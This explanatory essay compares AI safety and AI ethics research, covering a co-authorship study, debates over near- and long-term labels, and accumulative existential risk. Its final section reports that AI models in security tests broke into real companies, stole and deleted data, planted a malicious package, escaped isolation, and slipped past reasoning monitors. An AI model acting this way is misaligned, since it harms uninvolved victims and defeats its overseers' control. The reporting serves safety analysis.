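Joint measures need people who understand both kinds of problem. Roytburg and Miller looked for such people in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted papers and researchers by keywords and found that 83% of co-author links joined people in the same category. Only 9.5% of papers used terms from both fields. Chains of up to five co-author links connected 17% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been random.

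The separation is real but probably less severe than the study suggests. The study emphasizes that 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, but the figure was still 53% when the labels were shuffled at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors. Half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. "Safety" in the study also covers ordinary reliability, so the division is not exactly between long-term and present concerns.

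Separate communities compete less for staff in the short run, since an expert on employment discrimination can't easily switch to designing ways to contain a hostile AI. But they miss chances to share tools. Roytburg and Miller suggest tests that a model passes only if it resists attempts to get round its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. They also suggest using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to audit software for bias.

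The labels may add to the separation. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, an early and influential criticism of dividing the field by time, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the division mixes up how advanced an AI system is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain they are, and how extreme. These often don't go together. For example, a government could use today's face recognition to build a surveillance system that lasts for generations.

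Confusing them also leads people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni dismissed Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone also think the two labels led researchers to neglect what lies between them, such as the effects of current trends over the next five to ten years. A funder who uses only two headings may leave that work unfunded.

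### Harms that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system takes over, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Faked videos have made people distrust all news, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe official instructions, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier harms would have destroyed civilisation by itself.

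Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of AI harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. If she is right, preventing a present harm also slightly reduces long-term risk, much as cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide slightly reduces warming. Suppose that ten million serious AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, banks and power companies together raised the chance of a collapse that would kill a billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Each attack would then cause a tenth of a death on average, on top of its immediate damage. If a life is valued at $11.8 million, preventing one attack would be worth an extra $1.2 million.

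Those numbers are invented, and the comparison with climate change is weak here. Physicists can estimate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, and much of the gas stays in the air for centuries. Nobody has a similar estimate for the harm from fraud or fake videos, and societies sometimes repair that harm. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and answers that the modern world is much more closely connected, as Covid-19 showed. But connections also let one region help another, and the world recovered from Covid-19.

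Her argument also covers only some present harms, since she says that not all of them have existential implications. A biased hiring program, for example, seems far less likely to bring down a society than repeated attacks on its power supply. The two dangers also need different defences. She would use central controls like those on nuclear weapons against a decisive catastrophe, and a network of regulators watching different sectors against an accumulative one. A government that took both dangers seriously would have to fund both defences.

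### AI systems that broke into real companies

In September, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. It had disclosed three of the incidents in July. All four happened during security tests in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model connected to the internet.

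These present harms had victims. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

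Anthropic first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated. Its researchers then reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless in pursuing its task. It now calls this behaviour misaligned.

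That makes the incidents relevant to long-term alignment failure, though they fall well short of it. Each involved a single copy of a model trying to finish its assigned task. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between copies and no wider goal. It was judging its own products, but it has given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate.

When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later models. The later models did so only after stating, correctly, that the test was simulated, so the result may not predict how they would treat real companies.

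Properly cutting the tests off from the internet would have been a fairly simple precaution, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four incidents and protected the victims. But isolation may not hold more capable systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

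Monitoring has a similar weakness. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Better monitors would protect companies from break-ins now and might help people supervise much stronger systems later, so funding research to fix this weakness could address both present harms and long-term risks. Helping the translator who has lost her job would still require separate funding.
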